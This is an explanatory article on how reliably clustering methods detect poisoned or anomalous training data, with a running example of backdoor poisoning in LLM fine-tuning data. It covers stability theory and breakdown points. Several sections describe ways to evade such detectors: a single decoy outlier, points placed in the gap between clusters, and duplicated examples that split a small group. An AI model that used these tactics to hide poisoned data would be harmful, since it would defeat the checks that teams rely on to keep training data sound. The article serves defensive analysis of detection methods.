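# How reliably clustering detects anomalous training data, and how sensitive it is to small changes in the sample

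## What does it mean to look for bad training data by clustering?

Clustering sorts unlabelled data points into groups whose members resemble each other. One use of clustering in machine learning is to find bad training data. Engineers who suspect that some of their training examples are bad, but do not know which, can cluster the examples and look for a group that stands apart. The method's main attraction is that it does not require labelled cases of bad data. Its main weakness is that adding, removing or replacing a few examples can change which examples are grouped together.

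"Bad" training data can be poisoned, mislabelled or just odd-looking, and a clustering filter receives all of these mixed together. In data poisoning, someone deliberately places examples in the training data to change what the trained model does. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts such attacks by their aim. Availability poisoning degrades the model on everything, targeted poisoning changes its answers on a few chosen inputs, and backdoor poisoning changes its behaviour only on inputs that contain a particular trigger. The simplest technique is label flipping, in which the attacker submits examples with wrong labels. Careless annotators also produce wrong labels. Plenty of odd-looking data is neither poisoned nor mislabelled. Hennig (2023), in *Some issues in robust clustering*, notes that an outlier may be an error, irrelevant noise, the product of some special condition that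 nobody recorded, or a valid observation that lies far from the rest.

One reason to use clustering is that people are bad at spotting poisoned examples by eye. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a test in which 48 professional annotators inspected the products of 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisons that alter an example's features but leave its label correct. Another option is to compare the data with a reference set of verified clean examples. Existing detectors of this kind need 100 to 10,000 of them, and the set must be truly clean. For one detector, a single poisoned image among 100 pushed performance below the random baseline. Clustering needs no reference set, but it relies on the premise that poisoned examples typically differ from ordinary ones, which NIST gives for this whole family of filters.

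### From examples to a verdict

As a running example, suppose a team has 1,000 examples for fine-tuning a language model, that is, for training an existing model further on a narrower task. The examples come from several contributors. This is common, and Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *GradSentry* that it means any one source may be compromised. One contributor has slipped in 10 poisoned examples, and the team does not know which they are, or that there are any. A neural network has turned each text into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers chosen so that similar texts get similar lists.

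The poison ratio is therefore 1%. *CANARY* (2026), a paper on contaminated fine-tuning, reports that this is enough to implant misbehaviour that standard safety evaluations miss. It is less clear whether 10 examples would be enough. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that whether a backdoor takes hold depends much more on the number of poisoned examples than on their percentage. In their pretraining runs, 250 documents were enough for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but 100 were not. The number also mattered much more than the percentage in fine-tuning, where they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. This is a problem for clustering because the group to be found does not grow with the dataset. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

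The detection pipeline has five steps:

1. Choose a representation, the list of numbers that stands for each example. It can be an embedding, a model's internal activations, or the gradient (the change to the model's weights that the example calls for in training). Poison that stands out in one representation may be buried in another.
2. Reduce the dimension, say from 768 numbers to 10, usually by keeping the directions along which the examples vary most. With very many dimensions, distance becomes a poor guide to which points are near and which are far.
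3. Cluster the shortened lists.
4. Decide which cluster, if any, is suspect.
5. Remove the suspect examples, correct their labels, or hand them to a person.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) introduced a well-known example, activation clustering, in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. The method takes a classifier's last-layer activations for each class, reduces each activation vector to 10 numbers and splits the class into two clusters. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists the removal of suspicious samples among defences that act before training. That description fits activation clustering only loosely, because the defender must first train a network on the untrusted data to get activations to cluster.

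Detection happens in step 4, not in the clustering algorithm itself. Chen and colleagues note that their own method, k-means with two clusters, returns two clusters whether or not any data are poisoned, so the defender needs a further assumption. One is that the smaller cluster is the poisoned one, which is sensible only if the attacker controls less than half of the data. Another is that poisoned data form two compact groups, while clean data do not. A third, which takes more computation to apply, is that a model retrained without the suspect cluster will predict different labels for that cluster if its current labels are false.

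Any of these can fail. If 15 of the 1,000 fine-tuning examples were in Portuguese, they might well form a small cluster of their own, and a rule that rejects small clusters would throw them out. Hennig argues that a better algorithm won't fix this, because the data alone do not determine what separates a group of outliers from a legitimate cluster. Someone has to decide, for instance, how small a valid cluster may be.

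### k-means

The simplest of the common algorithms is k-means. The user fixes a number of clusters, K, and the algorithm looks for K centres c₁, …, c_K that make the average squared distance from each point to its nearest centre as small as possible. For n points x₁, …, xₙ the quantity to minimise is

Q = (1/n) Σᵢ minₖ ‖xᵢ − cₖ‖²

The algorithm starts with a set of centres, assigns every point to its nearest centre, then moves each centre to the mean of the points assigned to it. It repeats these two steps until nothing changes. Neither step can increase Q, so the process converges. But it may converge to a local optimum, an arrangement that no single step improves even though a better one exists, as von Luxburg (2010) explains in *Clustering stability*, a survey of the theory. Different starting centres can therefore give different clusters on the same data.

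The squared distances also make k-means rather insensitive to small groups. In the running example with K = 2, suppose that the 990 clean embeddings are roughly bell-shaped along their widest direction, with standard deviation σ, and that the middle of the poisoned group lies a distance D from the middle of the clean data, at right angles to that direction. Cutting the clean data in half across the widest direction lowers the summed squared distance by about 0.64σ² per example, or about 630σ² in all. Giving the 10 poisoned examples their own centre instead lowers it by about 9.8D², which is the larger reduction only when D exceeds about 8σ. When D is smaller, the best two-way split cuts the clean data down the middle and leaves the poisoned examples in one of the halves.

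### Gaussian mixtures and the number of clusters

A Gaussian mixture model starts from a story about where the data come from: each point was drawn from one of K bell-shaped distributions. The density of the data at a point x is then

g(x) = Σₖ wₖ φ(x; μₖ, Sₖ)

where wₖ is the weight of cluster k (the weights add up to 1) and φ is the Gaussian density with mean μₖ and covariance matrix Sₖ. The covariance sets the cluster's size, shape and tilt, so the clusters can be stretched ellipsoids, where k-means favours round ones. Membership is a matter of degree. The probability that x came from cluster k is that cluster's share of the density at x:

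wₖ φ(x; μₖ, Sₖ) / g(x)

A point midway between two clusters may get 0.5 for each, which tells an inspector that its assignment is close to arbitrary.

Fitting the model means finding the weights, means and covariances that make the observed data most probable. The usual method is expectation-maximisation (EM). *An introduction and tutorial to model-based clustering in education* (Scrucca, Saqr and colleagues, 2023) describes how EM alternates between computing every point's membership probabilities from the current parameters and re-estimating the parameters with those probabilities as weights, until the values stop changing. EM resembles k-means with soft assignments.

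Because the model assigns a probability to the data, it also offers a way of choosing K. The Bayesian information criterion, BIC, rewards fit and penalises parameters:

BIC = 2ℓ − ν log n

Here ℓ is the log-likelihood of the fitted model, ν is the number of free parameters and n is the number of points. A larger score is better in this form, but many texts flip the sign. The user fits models with one cluster, two clusters and so on, and keeps the one with the best score.

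Suppose the team has reduced its embeddings to 10 dimensions and gives each cluster 10 means and 10 variances, with no correlations between dimensions. Going from one cluster to two then adds 21 parameters, counting the extra weight, and raises the BIC penalty by 21 × log 1,000, or about 145 points. The log-likelihood has to rise by more than 72 to offset that. If the whole gain comes from the 10 poisoned examples, the density at each of them has to increase by a factor of roughly 1,400 on average. That can happen if they form a tight group far from the clean data, but not if they are loosely spread near it.

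An extra cluster can also appear when there is only one kind of data. Real clusters are never exactly Gaussian, and Hennig points out that with enough data, BIC will select several Gaussian components to approximate a single irregular cluster.

### Clustering with a noise set

Both methods assign every point to a cluster. McInnes and Healy (2017), in *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering*, call this partitioning and want to reserve the word "clustering" for methods that may leave points out, as density-based algorithms do. The best known of these, DBSCAN, takes two settings, a radius and a minimum number of points. A core point has at least that many points within the radius. Core points within the radius of each other, or linked by a chain of such core points, form a cluster. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Materials Theory and Computation* (2026), a point that is not core but lies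 within the radius of a core point is a border point, and every remaining point is noise.

The radius is hard to choose, and one radius rarely suits both dense and sparse regions. HDBSCAN removes the choice by going through all radii. As the radius shrinks, clusters split. If a piece has fewer points than a minimum cluster size set by the user, the algorithm treats those points as falling out of the parent cluster. If more than one piece is large enough, it treats those pieces as new clusters. It then keeps the clusters that persist over the widest range of scales.

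With a minimum cluster size of 15, the 10 poisoned examples cannot form their own cluster. At best, the algorithm labels them as noise, and the team has to decide whether to treat noise as suspect. If 200 ordinary examples are also labeled as noise and the team flags all of it, at most 10 of the 210 flagged examples are poisoned.

### Measuring a detector

That last figure is a precision, and judging a detector takes at least two more numbers. Recall is the share of bad examples that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of good examples that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are bad, and it is what matters to the person who has to act on a flag. Write p for the poison ratio, R for recall and F for the false positive rate. Out of n examples the detector flags pRn poisoned ones and (1 − p)Fn clean ones, so

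precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

If a detector flags at random, R equals F and the precision is simply p. For the running example, with p = 1% and a recall of 90%, the formula gives:

| False positive rate | Poisoned examples flagged | Clean examples flagged (expected) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 5% | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| 1% | 9 | 9.9 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 1 | 90% |

The same problem arises in computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that because intrusions are rare, the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. *Intrusion Detection*, a lecture from the University of Texas at Austin, gives the same example as the first row of the table: if 1% of traffic is an attack and the detector is right 90% of the time, about 92% of alarms are false.

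Researchers often report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. The F1 in the second row is 0.26. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 benign ones, and the best filter it tried reached an F1 of 0.378. The filters that were anomaly detectors had a cutoff matched to the true share of poisoned examples, which a real defender would not know.

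Some detectors work on one class at a time, and poison makes up a larger share of the target class than of the whole dataset. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) gives the conversion. If poison makes up a fraction p of the dataset, and the target class made up a fraction q before the attack, then the poisoned share of that class is p/(q + p). With p = 1% and q = 10%, that share is about 9%, so one paper may report as 1% the same attack that another reports as 9%.

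### Three ways a sample can change

The discussion so far covers one fixed set of 1,000 examples. Whether its clusters would stay the same if the examples changed depends heavily on who changes them.

The sample might have differed purely by chance, with the same contributors sending a different 1,000 examples. Von Luxburg defines a clustering algorithm's instability as the expected distance between the clusterings it produces on two samples from the same source. The number of poisoned examples would vary too. If each example has a 1% chance of being poisoned, any count from about 4 to 16 would be unsurprising. A team with only one sample can imitate this variation by clustering random subsamples, but these need to be large enough to include poisoned examples. A random 100 of the 1,000 has about a 35% chance of containing none.

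In adversarial addition, an attacker chooses the new points and may know which algorithm the defender runs. Good average results over random samples don't protect against such an attack, so the relevant measure is the worst case, the smallest number of well-placed points that can ruin the result.

Examples can be deleted at random, as when a file goes missing, or selectively, as when a defender removes the flagged examples and clusters the rest again. Replacing an example is equivalent to deleting it and adding another.

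## How much does a clustering change when the sample changes by chance?

How much a clustering changes between random samples depends mainly on whether one grouping of the data is clearly better than all the others. If so, different samples tend to produce that grouping. When two groupings are about equally good, which one a sample produces is a matter of chance, and a bigger sample doesn't make the result much more stable.

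### Measuring the change

Instability is an expected distance between clusterings, so it needs a definition of distance. Comparing cluster labels directly won't work, because the numbering is arbitrary. Von Luxburg uses the minimal matching distance: the share of points whose labels differ, after renumbering the clusters to make that share as small as possible. For two clusterings C and C′ of the same n points,

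d(C, C′) = min over π of (1/n) × #{i : C(xᵢ) ≠ π(C′(xᵢ))}

where π runs over all the ways of renumbering. Here are two clusterings of six points:

| | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First clustering | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second clustering | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second, renumbered | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The raw labels differ on five of the six points. After renumbering the clusters, only c differs, so the distance is 1/6. In *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*, Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál (2006) instead measure how often two points are together in one clustering and apart in the other. This happens for five of the 15 pairs, which are all the pairs that include c.

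Two separate samples may have no points in common. For k-means there is an easy fix, which is to assign each point of the other sample to its nearest centre and compare the clusterings on the combined set. Instability is then

Instab(K, n) = E[d(C_K(S), C_K(S′))]

for two independent samples S and S′ of size n.

This measure gives little weight to small groups. Suppose one clustering puts the 10 poisoned examples in their own cluster, and another puts them in a larger neighbouring cluster but is otherwise identical. The distance between the two clusterings is 0.01. A clustering can therefore look very stable overall even when the one group the team cares about forms its own cluster in some samples but not in others, which is why there are also checks on single clusters.

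### Ties

Rakhlin and Caponnetto (2006), in *Stability of K-Means Clustering*, worked out how much of the data has to change before the k-means result does. They assumed an ideal version of the algorithm that always finds the lowest possible Q, the average squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. The answer depends on how many sets of centres would minimize Q if it were averaged over the whole distribution the data comes from, rather than over one sample.

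If exactly one set of centres is best for the source, k-means is stable even when all the data are redrawn. On a large sample, Q is close, for every choice of centres at once, to its value for the whole source, so the best centres for the sample are nearly the best for the source. Because the source has only one best set, any nearly best set must be close to it. The clusterings of two independent samples therefore become arbitrarily close as the samples grow.

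If several sets are equally good, a nearly best set could be close to any of them. Rakhlin and Caponnetto proved that, in this case, changing far fewer than √n points makes no difference in the limit, but changing a number comparable to √n can switch the result from one solution to another.

In their example, the source produces two points, x₁ and x₂, with equal probability. The algorithm must place a single centre on one of them, and it picks the one with more examples. The gap between the two counts has a standard deviation of √n. With 100 examples that is 10, as in a split of 55 to 45, and moving 5 examples from one point to the other erases the lead. With 10,000 examples it is 100, as in a split of 5,050 to 4,950, and moving 50 erases it. The gap is within one standard deviation about two-thirds of the time, so these moves are usually enough, and they are a smaller share of the larger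 sample (0.5%, compared with 5% of the smaller one).

Those changes all push in the same direction, though, which random changes rarely do. If fresh draws replace 5 random examples out of 100, the majority has about a 10% chance of flipping, by a normal approximation. For 50 out of 10,000, the chance is about 3%. The √n figure is therefore more worrying for deliberate changes than for random ones. But redrawing the whole sample flips the majority half the time, whatever the sample size.

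Estimating instability from random subsamples of a single dataset can make a clustering look more stable than it is, because large subsamples overlap heavily. In the two-point example, two random subsamples that each contain 80% of the data would disagree only about 20% of the time on average, compared with 50% for independent samples, so a tie can look fairly stable. Smaller subsamples overlap less, but von Luxburg warns that subsamples that are too small may destroy the structure that the clustering is supposed to find.

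### The poisoned group on the next draw

A near-tie can easily happen in the running example. The best two-way split isolates the poisoned group at a distance of about 8σ, where σ is the clean data's standard deviation along its widest direction, but this figure assumes exactly 10 poisoned examples. One draw may contain 6 and the next 14. The distance needed falls as the group grows, from about 10σ with 6 poisoned examples to under 7σ with 14.

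The table gives the approximate share of draws on which the best two-way split isolates the poisoned group:

| Distance from the clean data | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 6σ | 1% | under 1% |
| 7σ | 17% | under 1% |
| 8σ | 50% | 50% |
| 9σ | 75% | 98% |
| 10σ | 87% | over 99% |
| 12σ | 97% | over 99% |

More data makes clustering find the best solution more reliably at 9σ, where that solution is unique. At 8σ there is a tie for best, and a sample ten times larger does not change the odds of finding each solution. A suspect group that appears in one sample but not the next may well be real and near this threshold, so its absence from the second sample is weak evidence that it appeared in the first by chance.

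The right-hand column assumes that the poison grows in proportion to the dataset. But Souly and colleagues found that a roughly constant number of poisoned examples can be enough for an attack. If the team collects 10,000 examples and still only 10 are poisoned, the poisoned group has to lie about 25σ away before the best split isolates it. The stability theorem still applies, but if the number of poisoned examples stays constant as the dataset grows, k-means converges to the solution for clean data. The table also treats examples as independent. If a single contributor supplied all the poison, a new sample might contain the whole group or none of it.

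### Does a stable clustering have the right number of clusters?

Many practitioners use stability to choose the number of clusters, K. They cluster perturbed copies of the data for each K in some range, compute the average distance between the resulting clusterings, and choose the K with the smallest average distance. The idea is that the algorithm has to split a real cluster if K is too large and merge real clusters if K is too small, and which clusters it splits or merges will vary from sample to sample. *Cluster Analysis with Resampling for Validation and Exploration (CARVE)* (2026) calls stability a necessary condition for trusting an interpretation of clusters.

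Stability is not enough to show that the number of clusters, K, is right. Ben-David and colleagues proved that, for large samples, any algorithm that minimises a suitable objective is stable if the objective has a unique minimum, whatever K is. They also proved that it is unstable if the data have a symmetry that turns one best solution into a different one. They conjectured that several minima always bring instability, and *Stability of Clustering* (Simon, 2007) reports a later proof of this for k-means. In large samples, stability therefore indicates that no two solutions tie for best, and such ties come mostly from symmetry.

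Von Luxburg illustrates this with pictures of three clusters and K = 2. In the symmetric picture, merging any two of the three clusters is equally good, so there are three best solutions. Two independent samples give the same one only a third of the time, and this instability correctly suggests that K is wrong. In the asymmetric picture, two of the clusters are closer together. Ideal k-means merges those two every time, so it is perfectly stable with the wrong K. It can also be stable when K is too large, because if one cluster is much bigger than the others, k-means always splits that one. In an even starker example from Ben-David and colleagues, the data is spread uniformly over an interval and has no clusters, but ideal k-means cuts it into K equal pieces and is stable for every K.

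In another of their examples, the data are uniform on two intervals, from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16, and K = 3, so the algorithm has to split one interval in half. When the intervals have equal weight, there are two equally good solutions, with centres at 2, 13 and 15 or at 1, 3 and 14, and they disagree on half of the data. If the right-hand interval has even slightly more weight, there is a single best solution, but k-means becomes stable only as the sample size goes to infinity. With a 51–49 division of the weight, a rough calculation suggests that k-means splits the heavier interval on about 66% of samples of 1,000 points and about 90% of samples of 10,000.

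Shamir and Tishby (2008), in *Model Selection and Stability in k-means Clustering*, replied that stability remains informative in large samples, provided that one looks at how fast instability vanishes. When the best solution is unique, instability shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so they multiplied it by √n. The result settles around a value that depends on K. In von Luxburg's simplified notation it is

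RInstab(K) = Σ ∫ Vᵢⱼ p(x) / ‖cᵢ − cⱼ‖ dx

where the sum runs over pairs of clusters, each integral runs along the boundary between clusters i and j, p is the density of the data there, and Vᵢⱼ measures how much the boundary moves between samples. If instability is 0.02 for one K and 0.06 for another at 1,000 examples, then at 100,000 it would be about 0.002 and 0.006. Both are tiny, but their ratio is the same.

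The formula also shows that stability scores are usually higher when cluster boundaries run through sparse regions. A poisoned group with an empty gap around it should lose few members when the boundaries shift slightly, while the membership of one on the fringe of the clean data will change. *Relating clustering stability to properties of cluster boundaries* (Ben-David and von Luxburg, 2008) bounds instability by the amount of data in a narrow tube around the boundaries, but also describes clusterings that are stable even though their boundaries run through dense regions.

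Shamir and Tishby's reply seems right, but the most stable K isn't necessarily the correct one, as they acknowledge. In one of their simulations, the data form three separate bell-shaped clusters, one farther away than the other two, and K = 2 is the most stable choice. In the same way, a poisoned group could be merged with a nearby clean cluster if another clean cluster is far away. They also proved that no sample size is large enough for every source of data.

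For text embeddings, stability may not favor any particular number of clusters. *Moving Past Single Metrics* (2025) describes reclustering short texts with a k-means-style method 100 times on 80% of the data, 100 times on 80% of the embedding dimensions and 100 times with new random seeds. Agreement with the original clustering barely varied with the number of clusters, especially above 10.

A group that appears in every random sample is reproducible, but it could just as well be half of a large cluster of clean data as a group of anomalies.

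### Same data, different clusters

We have assumed so far that the algorithm always finds the best solution, but k-means often stops at a local optimum, so a group can vanish between two runs on the same data. Von Luxburg distinguishes jittering, where a new sample slightly shifts the boundaries of one solution, from jumping, where the algorithm ends in a different solution. She suspects that jumping contributes more to the instability observed in practice.

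In *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm*, Bubeck, Meilă and von Luxburg (2009) studied why k-means can jump from one clustering to another. If every real cluster gets at least one starting centre, the centres tend to stay in the clusters where they started. For two well-separated bell-shaped clusters on a line, they proved that k-means with two centres, one starting near each mean, ends with one centre near each mean. With three centres, one cluster gets two of them, and which cluster that is depends on where the centres start.

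They also ran simulations with 100 points to separate the effect of drawing a new sample from the effect of choosing new starting centres. On easy data, the two gave similar instability scores. On harder data, such as ten clusters in ten dimensions, varying the starting centres still pointed to roughly the right number of clusters, but varying only the sample did not.

Small groups are harder to find because k-means is less likely to start on one of their members. If it starts from two randomly chosen examples out of the 1,000, the chance that at least one is poisoned is about 2%. When both are clean, the run may well split the clean data in two, even if isolating the poison would give a lower Q. If a run succeeds only when it starts with a poisoned example, 50 restarts find the group about 63% of the time.

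Better rules for choosing the starting centres exist, but they can also miss small groups. Bubeck and colleagues analysed a rule that picks many preliminary centres, runs one step of k-means, discards centres with few points, and then chooses centres that are far apart. The discarding step protects against outliers, but it could also remove a centre that sits on 10 poisoned examples. The theory covers small clusters if the user sets the minimum cluster size to match. For a minimum of 1% of the data and a 5% tolerance for missing a cluster, however, their formula gives about 760 preliminary centres, which is too many to be practical for 1,000 examples.

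Gaussian mixtures have the same problem, even with unlimited data. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models*, considered three equally common clusters, two fairly close together and one far away. EM can get stuck with one centre midway between the close pair and two centres on the distant cluster. This solution's likelihood can be arbitrarily worse than the best solution's.

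They then built mixtures in which clusters come in pairs, the pairs come in pairs, and so on, and showed that the chance of a good random start falls exponentially with the number of clusters. Their recursion gives an upper limit of 50% for 4 clusters, about 8% for 8, and about 0.1% for 16. These mixtures were designed as worst cases, and random starts may succeed more often on ordinary data.

When the true clusters are far enough apart, a bad local optimum has either one centre covering several true clusters or several centres sharing one true cluster, according to *Structures of Spurious Local Minima in k-means* (2020) and *Local Minima Structures in Gaussian Mixture Models* (2020). If a suspect group disappears from one run and a large cluster splits in two in that same run, a local optimum is a likely explanation.

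The team can check by rerunning the algorithm on the same sample from many starting points and comparing Q, or the likelihood. If the runs that contain the suspect group score clearly better, the other runs failed to find it. If the scores are nearly equal, the data fit clusterings with and without the group about equally well, and more restarts won't show which is right.

Another remedy is to fit more components than there are clusters. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Global Convergence of Gradient EM for Over-Parameterized Gaussian Mixtures*, proved that a variant of EM then reaches the true mixture from a random start with high probability, if the clusters are well separated. This requires on the order of m log m components for m clusters. Several components can then describe the same cluster, so someone has to decide which components belong together before calling any of them suspect.

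## How few chosen points can overturn a mixture model?

One added point can overturn a Gaussian mixture model if the user has fixed the number of clusters K and the point lies far enough from the rest of the data. If BIC chooses K instead, distant points do little damage, and points placed between two clusters are more dangerous.

### Two kinds of breakdown

Statisticians measure resistance to chosen points by the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of added or replaced points that can make an estimate arbitrarily bad. For the mean of n numbers, one added point is enough, because moving it towards infinity moves the mean towards infinity too, so the breakdown point is 1/(n + 1). For the median, the added points have to make up half of the data.

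A mixture has several means, covariances and weights, so it is less obvious what "arbitrarily bad" should mean. Hennig (2004), in *Breakdown points for maximum likelihood estimators of location-scale mixtures*, gave two definitions. Parameter breakdown of r components means that added points can push the mean or spread of each of those components beyond any limit, or its weight towards zero. Classification breakdown ignores the parameters and looks at which of the original points stay together. The similarity between an original cluster C and a new cluster D, counting only the original points, is

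γ(C, D) = 2|C ∩ D| / (|C| + |D|)

A cluster C has broken down if its similarity to every new cluster is 2/3 or less. If C loses half of its members and gains none, the similarity between the old and new versions of C is exactly 2/3.

In the running example, suppose one clustering isolates the 10 poisoned examples and the next puts them in a cluster with 490 clean ones. The poisoned group's similarity falls to 20/510, or 0.04, so the group has broken down. The similarity for the 490 clean examples is still 0.99. Under this definition, losing a small group counts as a breakdown, even though it would barely change an average over all points.

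### One outlier can take a whole component

In a fitted Gaussian mixture, the mean of component k is a weighted average of all the points:

μₖ = Σᵢ pᵢₖ xᵢ / Σᵢ pᵢₖ

where pᵢₖ is the probability that point i belongs to component k. For any one point, these probabilities add up to 1 over the K components, so an added point must have a probability of at least 1/K in one of them. If the point is a distance M away, it shifts that component's mean by roughly M/(K(n + 1)) or more, and this has no limit as M grows.

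A distant enough outlier typically takes over one component, leaving the other K − 1 to describe all of the original data. If r outliers are far from the data and from each other, they take r components. Hennig proved that for any r smaller than K, the breakdown point of r components is at most r/(n + r). With n = 1,000 examples, K = 2 and r = 1, this bound is 1/1,001.

The same limit holds for two popular alternatives. One replaces the normal distributions with t-distributions, whose heavier tails make distant points less improbable. The other adds a "noise" component, a uniform distribution over the whole range of the data. The t-distributions do, however, help prevent the loss of all K components at once. With ν degrees of freedom (fewer means heavier tails), the added points must make up at least 1/(ν + 1) of the data to cause that loss, or a quarter for ν = 3.

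k-means is no safer. *Robustness and Outliers*, a handbook chapter by García-Escudero and colleagues (2016), points out that an extreme enough outlier becomes a cluster on its own, so at least two of the original clusters have to merge.

An attacker could exploit this with a decoy. Suppose k-means with K = 2 would isolate the 10 poisoned examples, which lie at a distance D from the clean data. If the attacker adds one more example in another direction, a little over 3D away, then isolating that example reduces the summed squared distance more than isolating the poisoned group does. K-means then gives the decoy its own cluster and groups the poisoned examples with the clean data. The team can remove the decoy and cluster again, but the attacker needs only one example for each further decoy.

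### Fifty points and an outlier

The breakdown point doesn't measure how far away the outlier has to be. Hennig calculated this distance for a dataset of 50 points on a line, 25 around 0 and 25 around 5. The points in each group sit at evenly spaced quantiles of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, so the first group runs from about −1.8 to 1.8 and the second from about 3.2 to 6.8. With K = 2, all the models in the table below recover the two groups almost exactly. The table shows where one extra point has to lie to make the original 50 points merge into one cluster, with the second component describing only the extra point.

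| Model with K = 2 | Position of the extra point |
|---|---|
| Normal components | about 15.2 |
| t-distributions, 3 degrees of freedom | about 800 |
| t-distributions, 1 degree of freedom | about 3.8 million |
| Normal components plus uniform noise | about 35 million |

With normal components, an extra point slightly to the right of the data only stretches the second component, which then fits its own 25 points less well. The farther the point moves, the more this stretching lowers the likelihood. Once the point reaches about 15.2, the likelihood is higher if the point gets its own component and the other component covers both groups. A similar calculation for k-means gives a switch at about 23.

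The last row can be checked by hand. Describing the 50 points with one normal component instead of two lowers the log-likelihood by about 20. The extra point can either belong to the noise component, where its density is roughly 1 divided by the range of the data, or have its own normal component, as narrow as the model allows. The model needs a minimum width because a component that shrinks onto one point would otherwise have infinite likelihood. Hennig set the smallest standard deviation at 0.025, which gives a peak density of about 16. When the extra point is at 35 million, its density under its own component is about 560 million times its density under the noise component. The natural logarithm of 560 million is about 20, so giving the point its own component raises the log-likelihood just enough to offset the loss from describing the other 50 with one.

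These positions therefore depend on the minimum width. If it were ten times smaller, the last figure would be about 3.5 million.

All four models have the same breakdown point for one component, 1/51, but the difference between 15 and 35 million matters a lot in practice. A text-embedding network is unlikely to produce coordinates millions of standard deviations from the rest, and a simple range check would catch them if it did. So heavy tails and noise components probably offer protection here, even though they don't improve the worst case. Hennig also suggests that cases like this may need a more sensible measure than the breakdown point.

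### When BIC chooses K

If the model can add components, it can fit a distant outlier without taking a component away from the original data. On a line, each extra component has three parameters (a mean, a variance and a weight), so with 51 points it adds a BIC penalty of 3 log 51, or about 12. Merging the two groups would worsen BIC by about 40. The model with the better BIC therefore keeps both groups and adds a separate component for the outlier.

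A very large number of outliers could still merge the two groups, because the penalty for each component grows with the size of the dataset. Fitting the second group as a separate component raises the log-likelihood by about 20, and BIC subtracts (3/2) log N for that component, where N is the total number of points. The penalty exceeds the gain only when N passes about 650,000, which is consistent with Hennig's finding that merging two groups of 25 points would take more than 650,000 added outliers.

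Points in the gap between the two groups are much more effective. When Hennig added 13 equally spaced points between 1.8 and 3.2, or 21% of the enlarged dataset, BIC chose a single normal component for all 63 points. Hennig did not find a smaller set that worked, but the theorem rules out only a single point. With t-distributions of one degree of freedom, the same 13 points led BIC to choose three components, so neither group was lost.

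Breaking the clustering takes more added points when the groups are farther apart. If the groups are around 0 and 50 instead of 0 and 5, the theorem guarantees that it takes at least 12. For two very tight groups 100,000 apart, it takes at least 58, more than the 50 original points. But if an attacker can replace points instead of adding them, the breakdown point can't exceed the smallest cluster's share of the data, however far apart the clusters are, because replacing all of a cluster's members destroys it.

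Hennig doubts that merging two groups is a fault once added points fill the gap between them, since a sensible method should then report fewer clusters. That seems right for describing data, but it is a problem for a team looking for poison, because an attacker could add those points deliberately to merge the groups. Adding 3% of chosen samples was enough to subvert a malware clustering tool.

The protection against distant outliers also depends on the software finding the best solution. Hennig describes a dataset of 1,000 points, with three well-separated clusters of 300 points each and 100 widely scattered outliers. The best mixture has 103 components, three for the clusters and one for each outlier. With so many components, EM would be very slow and could usually get stuck in many local optima. Users typically set a much lower maximum for K, and once the outliers outnumber the spare components,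 the results for fixed K apply again. The two leading packages in 2004 also avoided or rejected one-point components, so Hennig judged their versions of the normal mixture with estimated K to be essentially non-robust.

### Dissolution

The classical breakdown point requires a fixed list of parameters, which doesn't exist when K can change. Hennig (2008), in *Dissolution point and isolation robustness*, developed the classification approach into a criterion for clustering methods in general. A cluster dissolves if, after points are added, the new clustering contains no cluster similar enough to it. The dissolution point is the analogue of the breakdown point for a single cluster. Robustness therefore depends on the cluster as well as the method, and one cluster may survive additions that dissolve another in the same dataset.

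This matters especially for small groups. In another example from the 2004 paper, Hennig put 45 points around 0 and 5 around 5, and let BIC choose K. Adding six points dissolved the small cluster: two copies of its lowest point and two of each of its two highest points. BIC then chose five components. One covered the large group, three each covered a stack of three identical points, and one covered the two remaining members of the small group. The similarity between those two points and the original five is 4/7, which is below 2/3. No parameter had broken down, since the means were still where the data were. Copies of a few examples can therefore split a small group, and someone who inspects the clusters one at a time may not recognise that the pieces belong together.

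With a uniform noise component, the best solution had one normal component for the 45 points and treated the other 5 as noise, so the small cluster never formed.

Hennig summarises the later theory in *Some issues in robust clustering*. When BIC chooses K, reasonably well-separated clusters survive the addition of outliers, possibly even a large percentage. This is not true of every method for choosing K. No method with a fixed K can be robust on data for which that K is wrong.

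### Fragile choices of K and covariance

Using BIC to choose between models adds another source of instability. In mclust, a widely used R package for Gaussian mixtures, BIC also selects the form of the covariance matrices, for example whether all clusters share one matrix. Hennig reports that two or more forms often have similar scores. A tiny change in the data can then lead BIC to select a different form, which can change the clusters substantially. The choice can also depend on whether EM got stuck in a degenerate solution.

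Suppose two covariance forms for the running example differ by only 2 BIC points. Removing a single example could reverse their order if that example's log-density is more than about 1 unit higher under the winning form than under the other. In 10 dimensions, the log-density of an example on the edge of a cluster could easily differ by that much. Hennig expects smoother behaviour if the clusters' widths are explicitly limited in how much they may differ, but the user has to choose the limit.

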